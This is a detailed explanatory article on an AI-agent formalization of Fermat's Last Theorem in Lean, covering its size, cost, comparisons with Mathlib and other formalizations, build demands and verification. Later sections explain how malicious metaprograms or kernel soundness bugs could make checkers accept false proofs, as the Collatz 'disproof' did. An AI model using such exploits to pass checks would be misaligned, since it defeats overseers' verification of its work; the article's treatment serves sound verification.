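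The run produced about 460 output tokens per line of the proof, but a line of Lean takes perhaps 10 to 30 tokens to write. Nearly all of the six billion output tokens must therefore have gone into reasoning, messages, reviews and drafts that are not part of the finished proof. Anthropic's published excerpts contain many examples. On day 8, Claude needed the class number of a certain algebra, which was either 1 or 2. It first recalled 1, noticed that this disagreed with a standard formula, and settled on 2 by a different method. On day 9, it found what it called "a beautiful route" to a lemma by counting the zeros of a function on a circle, realized that the tools for the count weren't available, and went back to its original plan. In the last minutes of the run, one agent decided to check the status of the final theorem every ten seconds.

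The Next Web estimates that the six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens. That would be about $10 per card, or a little over 2 cents per line. The article presents this only as an illustration, since the model was internal and Anthropic's own costs are below list price. The estimate also omits input tokens, which could be substantial when dozens of agents keep reading one another's statements.

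### Why the theorem count does not measure mathematics

Each of the 29,511 "theorems" is one card, so the total depends on how the agents divided the work. Prove2Me lets them add intermediate statements freely, without requiring a person to decide whether each one deserves to be a theorem. The same proof would have had about 560,000 theorems if the agents had posted every local lemma as a card, and could have had 5,000 if they had used fewer cards and longer proof files.

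Some cards state small facts, as an example from the agents' work on day 2 shows. Mazur's torsion theorem says which orders a rational point on an elliptic curve can have, where the order is the number of copies of the point that must be added together to reach zero. One case of the theorem excludes order 19. A point of that order would correspond to a solution of a certain equation in two unknowns, and a formula turns each such solution into a rational point on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. One card states that this curve has exactly three rational points: (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity, which serves as zero. Checking that (5, 9) is on the curve takes a line of arithmetic, since both sides equal 90, but proving that there are no other points is harder. This card adds one to the theorem count, as does Fermat's Last Theorem.

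A result's generality doesn't affect the count either. The lemma that an agent estimated on day 4 would take a few days, and that turned out to need Ribet's theorem, concerned semistable elliptic curves in general. Roughly, the proof needed a prime q whose exponent in the curve's discriminant is not a multiple of p. For the Frey curve, Claude saw that q = 2 works, because the exponent of 2 is 8 less than a multiple of 2p and an odd prime p doesn't divide 8. Either version would count as one card, although the special one takes a line of arithmetic and the general one depends on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Asher found that some intermediate results in the released code apply only to Frey curves, and that others put a construction behind an abstract interface instead of stating it as the source paper does.

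Named results are a better measure than cards of how much number theory the repository contains. There are far fewer named results, and a single one can span many cards. For example, the agents divided the Eichler–Shimura congruence, a classical result that connects modular forms with Galois representations, into sixteen steps. PROOF-PATH.md lists the named results.

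## Comparison with Mathlib and earlier formalizations

In its announcement, Anthropic compares the size of the new proof with that of Mathlib, the Lean library it builds on. The comparison is an obvious one, but Mathlib's size also depends on what one counts.

### Mathlib in autumn 2026

Mathlib dates from 2017. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), a statistical comparison of Lean libraries, reports that Mathlib has 2,358,000 lines and 254,173 declarations. Ullrich counted 8,312 files in early September.

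About two thirds of Mathlib's lines are code. In the thread that van Doorn started when Mathlib passed two million lines, Julian Berman ran two line counters over the library and two small companion folders. Both counted about 1.93 million lines, of which 1.25 million contained code and the rest were blank lines and comments. Berman guessed that the official total of two million also includes the repository's other files.

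Declaration counts vary more. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) gives 308,129 for February 2026, and *TheoremGraph* (2026) gives 351,397 for several versions combined. Rothgang's August slides list 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, 420,000 in total. Much of the gap is probably due to automatically generated declarations. If an author proves that x · 1 = x and adds the tag `to_additive`, Lean also generates the theorem x + 0 = x. Asher and Pellegrino leave out such copies, whereas Rothgang notes that many of the items on the slides are automatically generated.

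*Growing mathlib*, an earlier talk by Rothgang, gives Mathlib's size in 2020 as 140,000 lines. It grew by an average of roughly 300,000 lines a year from then until October 2025, and by about 430,000 in the year or so since. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) calls this growth linear and attributes it to strict human review. The figures show growth a little faster than linear, and Ilin is not a neutral source, since he runs a separate archive that AI agents maintain. Still, review capacity does look like a constraint. Between Rothgang's two talks, the number of contributors rose from 650 to 770, but the number of reviewers rose only from 53 to 60. At the recent pace, Mathlib would need about 30 years to grow by 13 million lines.

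Other proof assistants have large libraries too. *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, June 2025) listed eight systems with libraries of more than a million nonempty lines, among them Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq).

### "Over 5x" or "six times"

Anthropic's announcement puts the proof at "over 5x" the size of Mathlib, while Claude's assessment makes it six times. The difference comes mostly from rounding. Dividing 13 million lines by Mathlib's 2.36 million gives 5.5, and dividing 13.5 million gives 5.7, which rounds to six. Other ways of counting give anything from 1.4 to 7.3:

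| What one compares | Fermat proof | Mathlib | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 60,475 | 8,312 | 7.3 |
| All lines | 13.5 million | 2.36 million | 5.7 |
| Lines, leaving out the proof's generated boilerplate | 10.5 million | 2.36 million | 4.5 |
| Named items | 562,500 | 254,173 | 2.2 |
| Named items, counting the proof's repeated statements once | about 350,000 | 254,173 | 1.4 |

The last two ratios are slightly too low, because the Fermat figures leave out definitions and the Mathlib figure includes them. Even so, the proof is much closer to Mathlib in named items than in lines. Mathlib has about 9 lines per item, including comments, and the new proof has 23, or 19 without boilerplate. Items this long seem to be normal for AI-written Lean. The four AI-generated libraries in *Lean Census* average 17 to 21 lines per item, and the two human-written libraries it compares with Mathlib average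 10 and 15.

The repetition is unusual even among AI-generated libraries. In Asher and Pellegrino's figures, about 2% of Mathlib's theorems and 1 or 2% of those in the AI-generated libraries are stated twice, compared with about 40% of the theorem statements in the new proof's proof files. The two measures may not match exactly, but a gap this large is evidence that the repetition comes more from Prove2Me's isolation of cards than from AI authorship itself.

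Comparison is also difficult because a library and a proof have different purposes. A library that has a theorem about the sum of two continuous functions will usually have one about their difference and one about their product, even if nobody has needed them yet. Someone proving a single theorem includes only the ones the proof uses. In Asher and Pellegrino's data, Mathlib has more declarations that nothing else in the same library uses than any other library they measured, because its contributors state results for other people to use. Anthropic's count of 29,511 theorems has the opposite bias, since it includes only theorems that the final theorem depends on.

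People also write proofs differently when they are after one theorem. Asher and Pellegrino counted how often proofs establish an intermediate fact on the spot instead of stating it as a lemma that others could use. The average was 0.89 such facts per theorem in a collection of one-off proofs that the Mathlib community keeps outside the main library, compared with 0.21 in Mathlib and between 0.81 and 3.22 in the AI-generated libraries. So some of what looks like AI style in the new proof may be how anybody writes when proving a single theorem. Asher and Pellegrino didn't measure the Fermat proof itself, because building and analyzing it takes a lot of computation.

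Claude's assessment, which Anthropic quotes, calls the factor of six "a raw count of differently built things". The factor therefore does not show that the agents wrote six times as much mathematics in eleven days as Mathlib contains.

### Earlier formalizations by people

Another single proof is a better comparison than a library. The best-known earlier formalizations are in several different languages, each with its own commands and background library, so their line counts don't compare well with Lean's. The people and time involved give a clearer idea of how hard the work was:

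| Theorem | System | Finished | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem | Rocq | 2005 | Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner |
| Odd order theorem | Rocq | 2012 | 15 people, 6 years |
| Kepler conjecture (the Flyspeck project) | HOL Light and Isabelle | 2014 | team led by Thomas Hales, 11 years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Lean | 2022 | community effort, about 18 months |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture | Lean | 2023 | more than 20 people, 3 weeks |
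| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes (flt-regular) | Lean | published 2025 | 6 authors |
| Carleson's theorem | Lean | 2025 | 28 contributors |

The figures for the odd order theorem come from a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements can be built from commutative groups. The eighteen-month figure for the Liquid Tensor Experiment comes from Chen and colleagues. That project formalized a central lemma of a theory that Peter Scholze was developing. Carleson's theorem concerns the convergence of Fourier series, and Rothgang puts its formalization at 35,000 to 40,000 lines, about 1/350 of the length of the Fermat proof.

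The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recounts that Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 with 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* was reluctant at first, and Hales responded to the controversy by setting up Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally. The resulting formal proof settled a question that was still in dispute, which the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not do.

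The times in the table fall sharply, partly because later projects had more to build on. The library was about sixteen times as large when Claude's agents started on Fermat's Last Theorem as it had been in 2020. Terence Tao's group finished formalizing the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture before anyone submitted the original paper to a journal. In an interview quoted by Bailey, Tao explains that they worked so quickly by splitting the proof into many small steps for different people. Prove2Me divides work among agents in much the same way.

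### The Imperial project

The Imperial project is the human effort closest to the new proof. It has about £1 million in British public funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, running from October 2024 to September 2029.

As the Xena post explains, Buzzard promised the funder a reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, rather than a full proof. Lean would check everything after that point, and the project would assume the older results for now. Anthropic's agents have gone further and proved the whole theorem. But their proof does nothing to fulfill Buzzard's two other promises, which were to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a "dynamic document" in which people can explore the modern proof. He calls the second promise perhaps the most important.

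The two projects follow different arguments. Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of the 1990s, while the Imperial project follows a more modern route, planned largely by Richard Taylor, that needs neither the Langlands–Tunnell theorem nor Ribet's theorem. According to Claude's assessment, the Imperial project is working toward a general modularity lifting theorem, whereas the agents proved only the case they needed. The Imperial project currently assumes several results, including Mazur's torsion theorem and cyclic base change, a method for transferring modular forms and their relatives from one number system to a larger one.

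The overlap is greatest at the beginning, where the agents followed the Imperial project's blueprint for the reduction to the Frey curve. A blueprint is a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that contributors turn into Lean piece by piece. This one is 86 pages long and covers only the first phase of the project.

Claude reported that it couldn't find a reliable current size for the Imperial code. The best available figure is probably from *TheoremGraph*, which lists 2,368 declarations in June 2026 for a library called FLT, the name of the Imperial repository. Two other libraries in the same table allow a rough guess at the number of lines. Carleson's theorem has 2,852 declarations in 35,000 to 40,000 lines, or about 13 lines each, while Mathlib has about 6 lines per declaration by the same count. At those rates, the Imperial code would have roughly 15,000 to 33,000 lines, well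 under 1% of the new proof.

That figure understates the project's output, because contributors move its general results into Mathlib as they go. It is also a poor measure of progress toward the theorem. People write the code for others to read, and human reviewers approve every change, so a thousand lines of it take far more care than a thousand lines of machine-written proof.

### AI-written formalizations of 2026

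The Fermat proof came midway through a year in which AI-written formalizations grew very fast. Chen and colleagues mention two earlier ones. Urban used a single coding agent to formalize point-set topology, the general theory of continuity and nearness, in about 130,000 lines. Gloeckle and colleagues used a large swarm of agents to formalize a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics in about a week. The swarm projects that Chen and colleagues describe used tens of thousands of agents on five-figure budgets. Anthropic used dozens of agents for the Fermat proof, so its much larger size can't be explained by a larger number of agents.

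A quantum computing project gives an idea of the pace of autoformalization in the first half of the year. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports 126,367 lines in 337 files, finished on 24 June after 110 days, or about 1,150 lines a day. The agents on the Fermat proof averaged nearly 1.2 million lines a day, but this overstates how much faster they were because the Fermat total includes boilerplate and a lot of copied code.

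The most striking comparison is with the classification of finite simple groups. Every finite group is built from simple groups, roughly as every whole number is a product of primes. The classification is the theorem that each finite simple group either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, puts its proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, though some people put the total closer to 10,000 pages (Scientific American, 2015).

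By August 2026, a team at Tsinghua University and elsewhere had used an AI system called FormaTheoria to formalize four theorems on the way to the classification, including the odd order theorem. According to 韩's article of 3 September, this took about six months and produced 994,000 lines. One of the researchers said in the article that a complete formal classification was still very far off. Axiom released one on 26 October. Its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the result has about 43.1 million lines.

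The classification is therefore more than three times as long as the Fermat proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations, or 21 lines each, very close to the Fermat average. Mathematicians also learned something new about the literature from this formalization, which by Buzzard's account they did not from the Fermat proof. The team found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to prove the theorem another way.

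On 4 November Axiom released a second project larger than the Fermat proof. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a formal version, some 16 million lines long, of an online reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. The formal version differs from the two proofs because Axiom intends it as a library from which others can import definitions and theorems. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that anyone can contribute to, has 6.5 million lines according to *Lean Census*, and Ilin's Lean Pool has 3.2 million lines from 211 projects, 70 of them written by people.

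### Formal length and printed length

The de Bruijn factor, the ratio of formal to informal length after compression, is one way to compare formalizations of very different subjects. Compression matters more than usual for the Fermat proof because a compressor can replace repeated text with a short reference to an earlier copy. The generated preambles and duplicated lemmas would therefore count for much less than they do in the line total.

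Counting lines per printed page is cruder but easier, and it still shows how much the answer depends on the choice of informal text. The two 1995 papers have 129 pages. Anthropic's companion document also cites eight other papers on the mathematics, which bring the total to 624 pages, not counting the two books on its list. Buzzard speaks of thousands of pages, so the table uses both 2,000 and 5,000.

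| Formalization | Lines | Pages | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, counting only the two 1995 papers | 13 million | 129 | 101,000 |
| Fermat, counting all ten cited papers | 13 million | 624 | 21,000 |
| Fermat, if the literature has 2,000 pages | 13 million | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Fermat, if it has 5,000 pages | 13 million | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 15,000 | 2,900 |
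| Stacks Project | 16 million | 7,500 | 2,100 |
| FormaTheoria's four theorems | 994,000 | 1,037 | 960 |

The first figure makes the Fermat proof look absurdly long, but it falls by a factor of almost 40 if the literature has 5,000 pages. At the rates of Axiom's two projects, 13 million lines would correspond to between 4,500 and 6,100 pages, which fits Buzzard's description. So the proof is probably about as long as one should expect from current AI systems formalizing that much mathematics.

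Both 2,000 and 5,000 are estimates, though, and a careful count would be difficult. It should leave out background that Mathlib already contains, because the agents didn't have to formalize it again, and the parts of each source that the proof doesn't use. For example, Mazur's 1978 paper is among the ten, even though the agents followed his 1977 argument.

A printed page of mathematics has perhaps 45 lines, so even 2,600 lines per page means nearly 60 lines of Lean for each printed line, while a typical de Bruijn factor is 4. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because lines of Lean are often short and the de Bruijn factor uses compressed text, but that is unlikely to explain all of the fifteenfold gap. Boilerplate and copies account for some of it, and most of the rest is presumably the wordiness that *Lean Census* found in other AI-written code. FormaTheoria's lower figure suggests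 that AI systems can be more concise, although its pages come from a different subject and may be easier to formalize.

### Is it the longest proof ever?

Anthropic called the Fermat proof "the largest Lean proof ever constructed". This seems to have been true on 4 September but stopped being true 52 days later, when Axiom released the classification. SiliconANGLE incorrectly called the code the "largest-ever file of its kind"; it consists of about 60,000 files.

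It was also never the longest proof of any kind. The printed classification of finite simple groups is usually considered the longest proof written by people, and computers have produced far longer ones. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether the positive whole numbers can be colored red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all get the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The proof of impossibility took up about 200 terabytes.

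They translated the question into a formula in which each variable is true or false, according to whether a number is red or blue. Since 3² + 4² = 5², for instance, the formula contains two conditions on the numbers 3, 4 and 5:

- at least one of them is red;
- at least one of them is blue.

A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that satisfy all such conditions at once. If there are none, it can output a proof, a long list of further conditions that each follow from earlier ones, ending in a contradiction. Each step is tiny, and a simple program can check it.

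Even if every line of the Fermat code were 100 characters long, the code would take up about 1.35 gigabytes, and the coloring proof would be roughly 150,000 times as large. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the computer expands compact Lean source into a much longer, more detailed proof. Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* contains Mathlib in the expanded form that proof checkers read. It has 112.1 million lines, about 48 times as many as the source, and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. If the Fermat proof expands at the same rate, it would reach more than 600 million lines and about 34 gigabytes, and the coloring proof would still be about 6,000 times as large.

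## Building and checking the code

Lean checks the proof by compiling every file in the repository, and few people own a computer that can do this. According to Claude's assessment, which Anthropic quotes, a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recalls that his own machine ran out of memory very quickly. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the build worked.

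On a large enough machine, these are the usual commands for a project that depends on Mathlib (Lake is Lean's build tool):

```
lake exe cache get    -- download a compiled copy of Mathlib
lake build            -- compile everything else
```

Lean files can run programs while Lean compiles them, so building unread code is about as risky as running it. Buzzard used a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

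The 512 GiB memory requirement is modest for a 96-core machine, at 5.3 GiB per core. Lean compiles many files at once, and each one needs memory. A smaller machine could probably complete the build by compiling fewer files at a time, if it has enough memory for any single file.

Xena reports that Lean can be sluggish when jumping from file to file in this repository, even with 500 GB of memory. This is probably because the editor has to load everything a file imports before it can show anything useful about it.

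### Comparison with Mathlib's build time

Buzzard found that the code takes "nearly 20 times" as long to compile as Mathlib, but published timings of Mathlib suggest a higher ratio. These timings come from Limperg's *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2* (2025), which covers Amazon servers of different sizes, and from a talk by Ullrich in April 2026, which gave a newer figure.

| Mathlib build | Machine | Time | Fermat build compared with this |
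|---|---|---|---|
| Limperg, April 2025 | 96 cores | 11 min 38 s | 30 times as long |
| Ullrich, April 2026 | AMD EPYC 9455, about 23 cores busy on average | 9 min 30 s | 37 times as long |
| Buzzard, September 2026 | 96 cores | about 18 min, if his Fermat build also took 5 h 52 min | nearly 20 times as long |

The ratios differ mainly because the Mathlib times differ. Limperg timed an older Mathlib, with roughly a fifth fewer lines, on the fastest type of server he tried, and he found large differences between processors with the same number of cores. Ullrich used another processor and a newer version of Lean. Buzzard presumably built both projects on one machine, so his ratio is the best of the three for predicting build times on similar hardware.

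Comparing build times may still understate how much more computation the Fermat proof needs. Building Mathlib doesn't keep 96 cores busy, because many of its files have to wait for others. In Limperg's tests, it took 12 minutes 49 seconds on 64 cores and 12 minutes 51 seconds on 192. Ullrich's Mathlib build used about 3.6 core-hours (one core-hour is one core working for an hour). If the Fermat build keeps all 96 cores busy throughout, it uses 563 core-hours, more than 150 times as many, though the real figure is probably lower. The Fermat build could also slow down more on a smaller machine. Going from 96 cores to 16 makes the Mathlib build 2.6 times slower, but could make the Fermat build up to six times slower, or about 35 hours.

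Even the ratio of 20 is far more than the difference in length, since the proof has only 5.7 times as many lines as Mathlib. I.e. an average line takes about 3.5 times as long. There are several plausible causes:

- The number of files. Lean loads a file's imports each time it compiles one. Carneiro and Morrison (2024) discussed this cost for Mathlib, and Carneiro said that it grows with the size of the library multiplied by the number of files, but was "very much not a dominant factor" there. The Fermat project has seven times as many files.
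- Slow proofs. Lean has a heartbeat limit, a cap on the computation it may spend on one declaration. The project's default is 20 times Lean's own, and about 11,700 files set their own limits, some of them 2,000 times Lean's default and some with no limit at all. Mathlib has five such lines. A high limit doesn't prove that a proof is slow, since an agent may have raised it just to be safe, but it is unlikely that so many files would need one if the proofs were quick.
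- Repeated lemmas. Lean checks every copy of a lemma again.

Determining how much each cause contributes would require profiling the build. Anthropic credits the separation of statements from proofs with faster compilation during the run, but this separation doubles the number of files per theorem and does not speed up a build from scratch.

Lean's module system might reduce the memory needed. In his talk, Ullrich reports that the system makes 64% of Mathlib's data private to individual files, which reduces the memory needed to import Mathlib by 48%. Proofs are always private, so a project that consists almost entirely of proofs could benefit at least as much.

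### The checks, in order

The platform's own check came first. Prove2Me compiles each proof against only the statements of its children, so acceptance rules out a faulty inference inside a card but doesn't show that the cards fit together. The "proved" label on the final theorem is a status in a database. Shortly after the last card closed, one agent still listed the final theorem as open, based on an earlier query, although the step below it was already marked as proved. At 10:25 that evening, Claude told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

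The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. Claude's plan for this recheck had three parts:

1. Match the type of every proof to the statement on its card.
2. Confirm that each proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms and the children it declares.
3. Confirm that the dependency graph has no loops and that every chain in it ends in theorems with no children.

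If all three hold, the final theorem follows, because every assumption is proved somewhere lower in the graph. This rules out circular arguments and errors in the platform's records. But the conclusion still depends on whatever script compared the cards and followed the links.

A day later, the team removed that dependence by building the whole tree as one Lean project, in which Lean itself connected each theorem to the proofs beneath it. The build fails if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three, or if a `sorry` remains anywhere. The build also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. People wrote Mathlib's statement independently of this project, so the derivation would probably have failed if the agents had, say, left out a case.

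The remaining possibility is that the project interferes with Lean. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run during compilation and generate or alter code. A malicious one could add a theorem without the kernel checking it, or change what a symbol means so that `a ^ n` still looks like a power but isn't one. Ordinary compilation can't rule out either, because the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel.

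### Comparator and nanoda

Comparator deals with this problem. It needs a short reference file that the person checking the proof trusts. For this theorem, the file could contain the statement that Asher prints, with `sorry` in place of the proof. With words for the conditions on the four numbers, it looks like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat_last_theorem (conditions on n, a, b and c) :
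    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* builds the reference file and the project in separate sandboxed steps and exports both to a plain format. It confirms that the theorem's statement and every definition the statement uses are the same in both, so a project with its own version of `^` would fail. Then it checks the axioms against a permitted list. Finally, it runs Lean's kernel again on everything the project exported, without the project's metaprograms running alongside.

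Anthropic ran comparator on the released files, using a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and the proof passed. Buzzard ran it too and got the same result. His run was more valuable because he had no stake in the proof being right, although he used a machine that Anthropic supplied.

Comparator's guarantee has conditions, and one is easy to break by accident. The person running it must not have compiled the untrusted project in the same environment beforehand, because a malicious file could have altered the reference file. Anyone repeating the check should therefore start from a fresh copy and run comparator before `lake build`. Comparator can also check a project that somebody else has built, without compiling the source again. That could save most of the six hours, though comparator still has to replay the proof.

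Comparator also depends on Lean's kernel being correct. To rely less on it, Anthropic ran nanoda, a separate implementation of the kernel's rules in Rust, which accepted every declaration. Anthropic had patched nanoda for speed, and says that the patches are published and leave its typing rules unchanged. The need for such patches isn't surprising if the exported proof, like Mathlib's, is about 48 times as long as its source. A false proof would therefore have to pass two kernels written by different people. Comparator can optionally run nanoda itself, but Buzzard mentions only comparator.

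### Why nobody has to read the 13 million lines

What remains to be trusted is the statement, the three axioms, and the programs that do the checking. The statement is short, but it still needs a careful reader. Buzzard gives this version as an example of what can go wrong:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, so a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement in Anthropic's repository avoids this by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0.

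The definitions in between don't need the same trust. If the agents had defined "modular" so loosely that every elliptic curve qualified, they could easily have proved that the Frey curve is modular, but they would have got stuck at Ribet's theorem, which needs an actual modular form whose level it can lower. If the definition had been too strict, they could have got past Ribet's theorem but couldn't have proved that the Frey curve is modular. The kernel accepted both steps with the same definition, so the definition is good enough for this argument, whether or not a number theorist would recognize it.

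The same goes for the restricted versions of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems. If a theorem covers only Frey curves, Lean will reject a later proof that applies it to anything else. But anyone who wants to cite one of these intermediate theorems does have to read its definitions.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. In Axiom's project, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard writes that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups. Even if every checker accepted the proof of the classification, it would still be uncertain whether the project had proved the intended theorem.

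### Bugs in Lean itself

The checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, two weeks before the run, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof. It was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, which is a bug that lets the kernel accept a false statement.

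The bug was in how the kernel handled certain inductive types. An inductive type is one that an author defines by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This definition is nested, since `Tree` appears inside another type, `List`. To check a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a list type that holds only trees. Some types take a phantom parameter, which is an input that isn't used in any of the ways to build a member of the type. According to the Lean team's account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, phantom parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. By putting a meaningless expression in a phantom parameter, an attacker could get the kernel to accept a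 proof of `False`, from which any statement follows.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's example to a small proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the bug worked even against comparator, because a malformed definition survives the export and comparator then replays it through the same faulty kernel.

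nanoda didn't have this bug. It did check the phantom parameters, but it had an unrelated gap of its own, and Kumar's file used an expression that fell into that gap. Its developers had fixed the gap about a week before Gopinathan's report, so a current copy would have rejected the file. Another checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug because its handling of inductive types is a port of the official code. A second kernel is useful only to the extent that its author really wrote it separately.

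This wasn't the only bug that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, five of which fix soundness bugs, and two of those five could get past comparator. The table compares three kernel bugs with the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits published on 9 September:

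| Fault | Stable versions affected | Would comparator catch it? | Would nanoda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variables inside certain definitions (#14484) | before 4.32.1 | yes | not needed |
| Unchecked phantom parameters (#14576) | before 4.32.2 | no | yes, if up to date |
| Misjudged universe levels, which Lean uses to stop types from containing themselves (#14613) | before 4.33.0 | no | yes |
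| String slicing | up to 4.33.1 | yes, as a fourth axiom | not needed |

Some older versions may have received separate patches. The string fault was the last to be fully fixed, in the test release 4.34.0-rc1. It is the least worrying of the faults for this proof, because anyone who prints the axioms will see it.

The agents originally wrote the proof for Lean 4.30, which came before all of these kernel fixes. Unless Anthropic used a patched copy, the platform's check, the recompilation and the first single-project build all ran on a kernel with known bugs. But by the end of August Anthropic had moved the code to Lean 4.33, and rebuilding it there rechecked every proof with a repaired kernel. The fix to nanoda was more than two weeks old when the run began.

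An accidental exploit is very unlikely. Only a metaprogram that sends a definition straight to the kernel can trigger the phantom-parameter bug, because Lean's normal front end catches the malformed expression first. The agents would have had to write such a metaprogram on purpose. Buzzard's agent flagged only about 100 lines as neither definitions nor proofs, and Buzzard inspected them and found no such metaprogram.

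More bugs probably remain. AI models helped find three of the faults described here within two months, and Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the phantom-parameter bug, suggested that strong models explain why that bug and nanoda's gap were found so close together. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz episode, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. A new kernel bug would be a reason to recheck the Fermat proof with a repaired checker, which takes some hours on a large machine. There would be reason to doubt the theorem only if the repaired checker rejected the proof, and even then Wiles's printed proof would be unaffected.

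## Reading the code

People may want to read a checked proof even if they don't doubt it. A number theorist may want to know how the code defines "modular", or how much of Ribet's theorem it contains. A Lean user may want an argument to adapt. But nobody is likely to read the whole repository. At two seconds a line, 13.5 million lines would take about 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Reading only the 29,511 theorem statements, at a minute each, would take about twelve full-time weeks.

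### A reading order

It makes sense to start with the short texts, since many readers won't need the long ones:

1. The final statement, `fermat_last_theorem`. It uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so there is nothing to look up.
2. PROOF-PATH.md, which gives the strength of each named result as the agents proved it. Somebody who only wants to know whether the repository contains Mazur's theorem for all elliptic curves can stop here. Anthropic's announcement also mentions a written walk-through of the proof on GitHub.
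3. The HTML pages, which open in an ordinary browser.
4. The definition files and statement files. To find out what a term means, search for it by name. For example, `grep -rl IsModular Definitions` lists the definition files that use this notion of modularity, including `Def_FLTPrelim_Modularity.lean`.
5. The proof files, and only those for results that really matter to the reader.

The imports at the top of a proof file roughly outline the argument. The main theorem is usually near the bottom because it has to come after the local lemmas it uses. For reading the lines in between, the README of flt-regular, *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*, recommends "go to definition" in Lean's editor, which jumps from a name to its source, and the goal view, which shows what remains to be proved at each line. Both need compiled copies of the imported files.

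Often the statements are enough, as they were when Claude identified the code's route to Mazur's theorem. An elliptic curve with a rational point of order p gives a rational point x on a modular curve, which has two special points called the cusps 0 and ∞. One step of Mazur's 1977 argument rules out the case where x reduces to ∞ modulo 3 but to 0 modulo some other prime ℓ. Claude matched this step to three statements about a group J̃ built from the modular curve:

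- J̃ has only finitely many rational points, so the difference x − ∞ has finite order in it.
- Reduction modulo 3 or ℓ never sends a nonzero element of finite order to zero.
- The difference 0 − ∞ is not zero in J̃.

Since x reduces to ∞ modulo 3, the difference x − ∞ reduces to zero modulo 3, so the difference must be zero. But x − ∞ reduces to 0 − ∞ modulo ℓ, so 0 − ∞ would also have to be zero, and it isn't.

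The main argument in the code starts at p = 17, probably because of the order of 0 − ∞, which is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For p = 13 the order is 1, so 0 − ∞ is zero and the argument fails. For p = 17 it is 4, and it is never 1 for a larger prime. The argument would also work for p = 11, but flt-regular already covers that prime.

### Comments, names and long proofs

Mathlib requires a doc string, a short explanation in ordinary language, on every definition and major theorem. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the Imperial project's online plan, shows one of Mathlib's. Here it is above the start of a definition from Anthropic's code:

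```
-- Mathlib
/-- Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem over the naturals for a given exponent. -/
def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop := ...
```

-- Anthropic's release
def IsModularModel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) : Prop := ...
```

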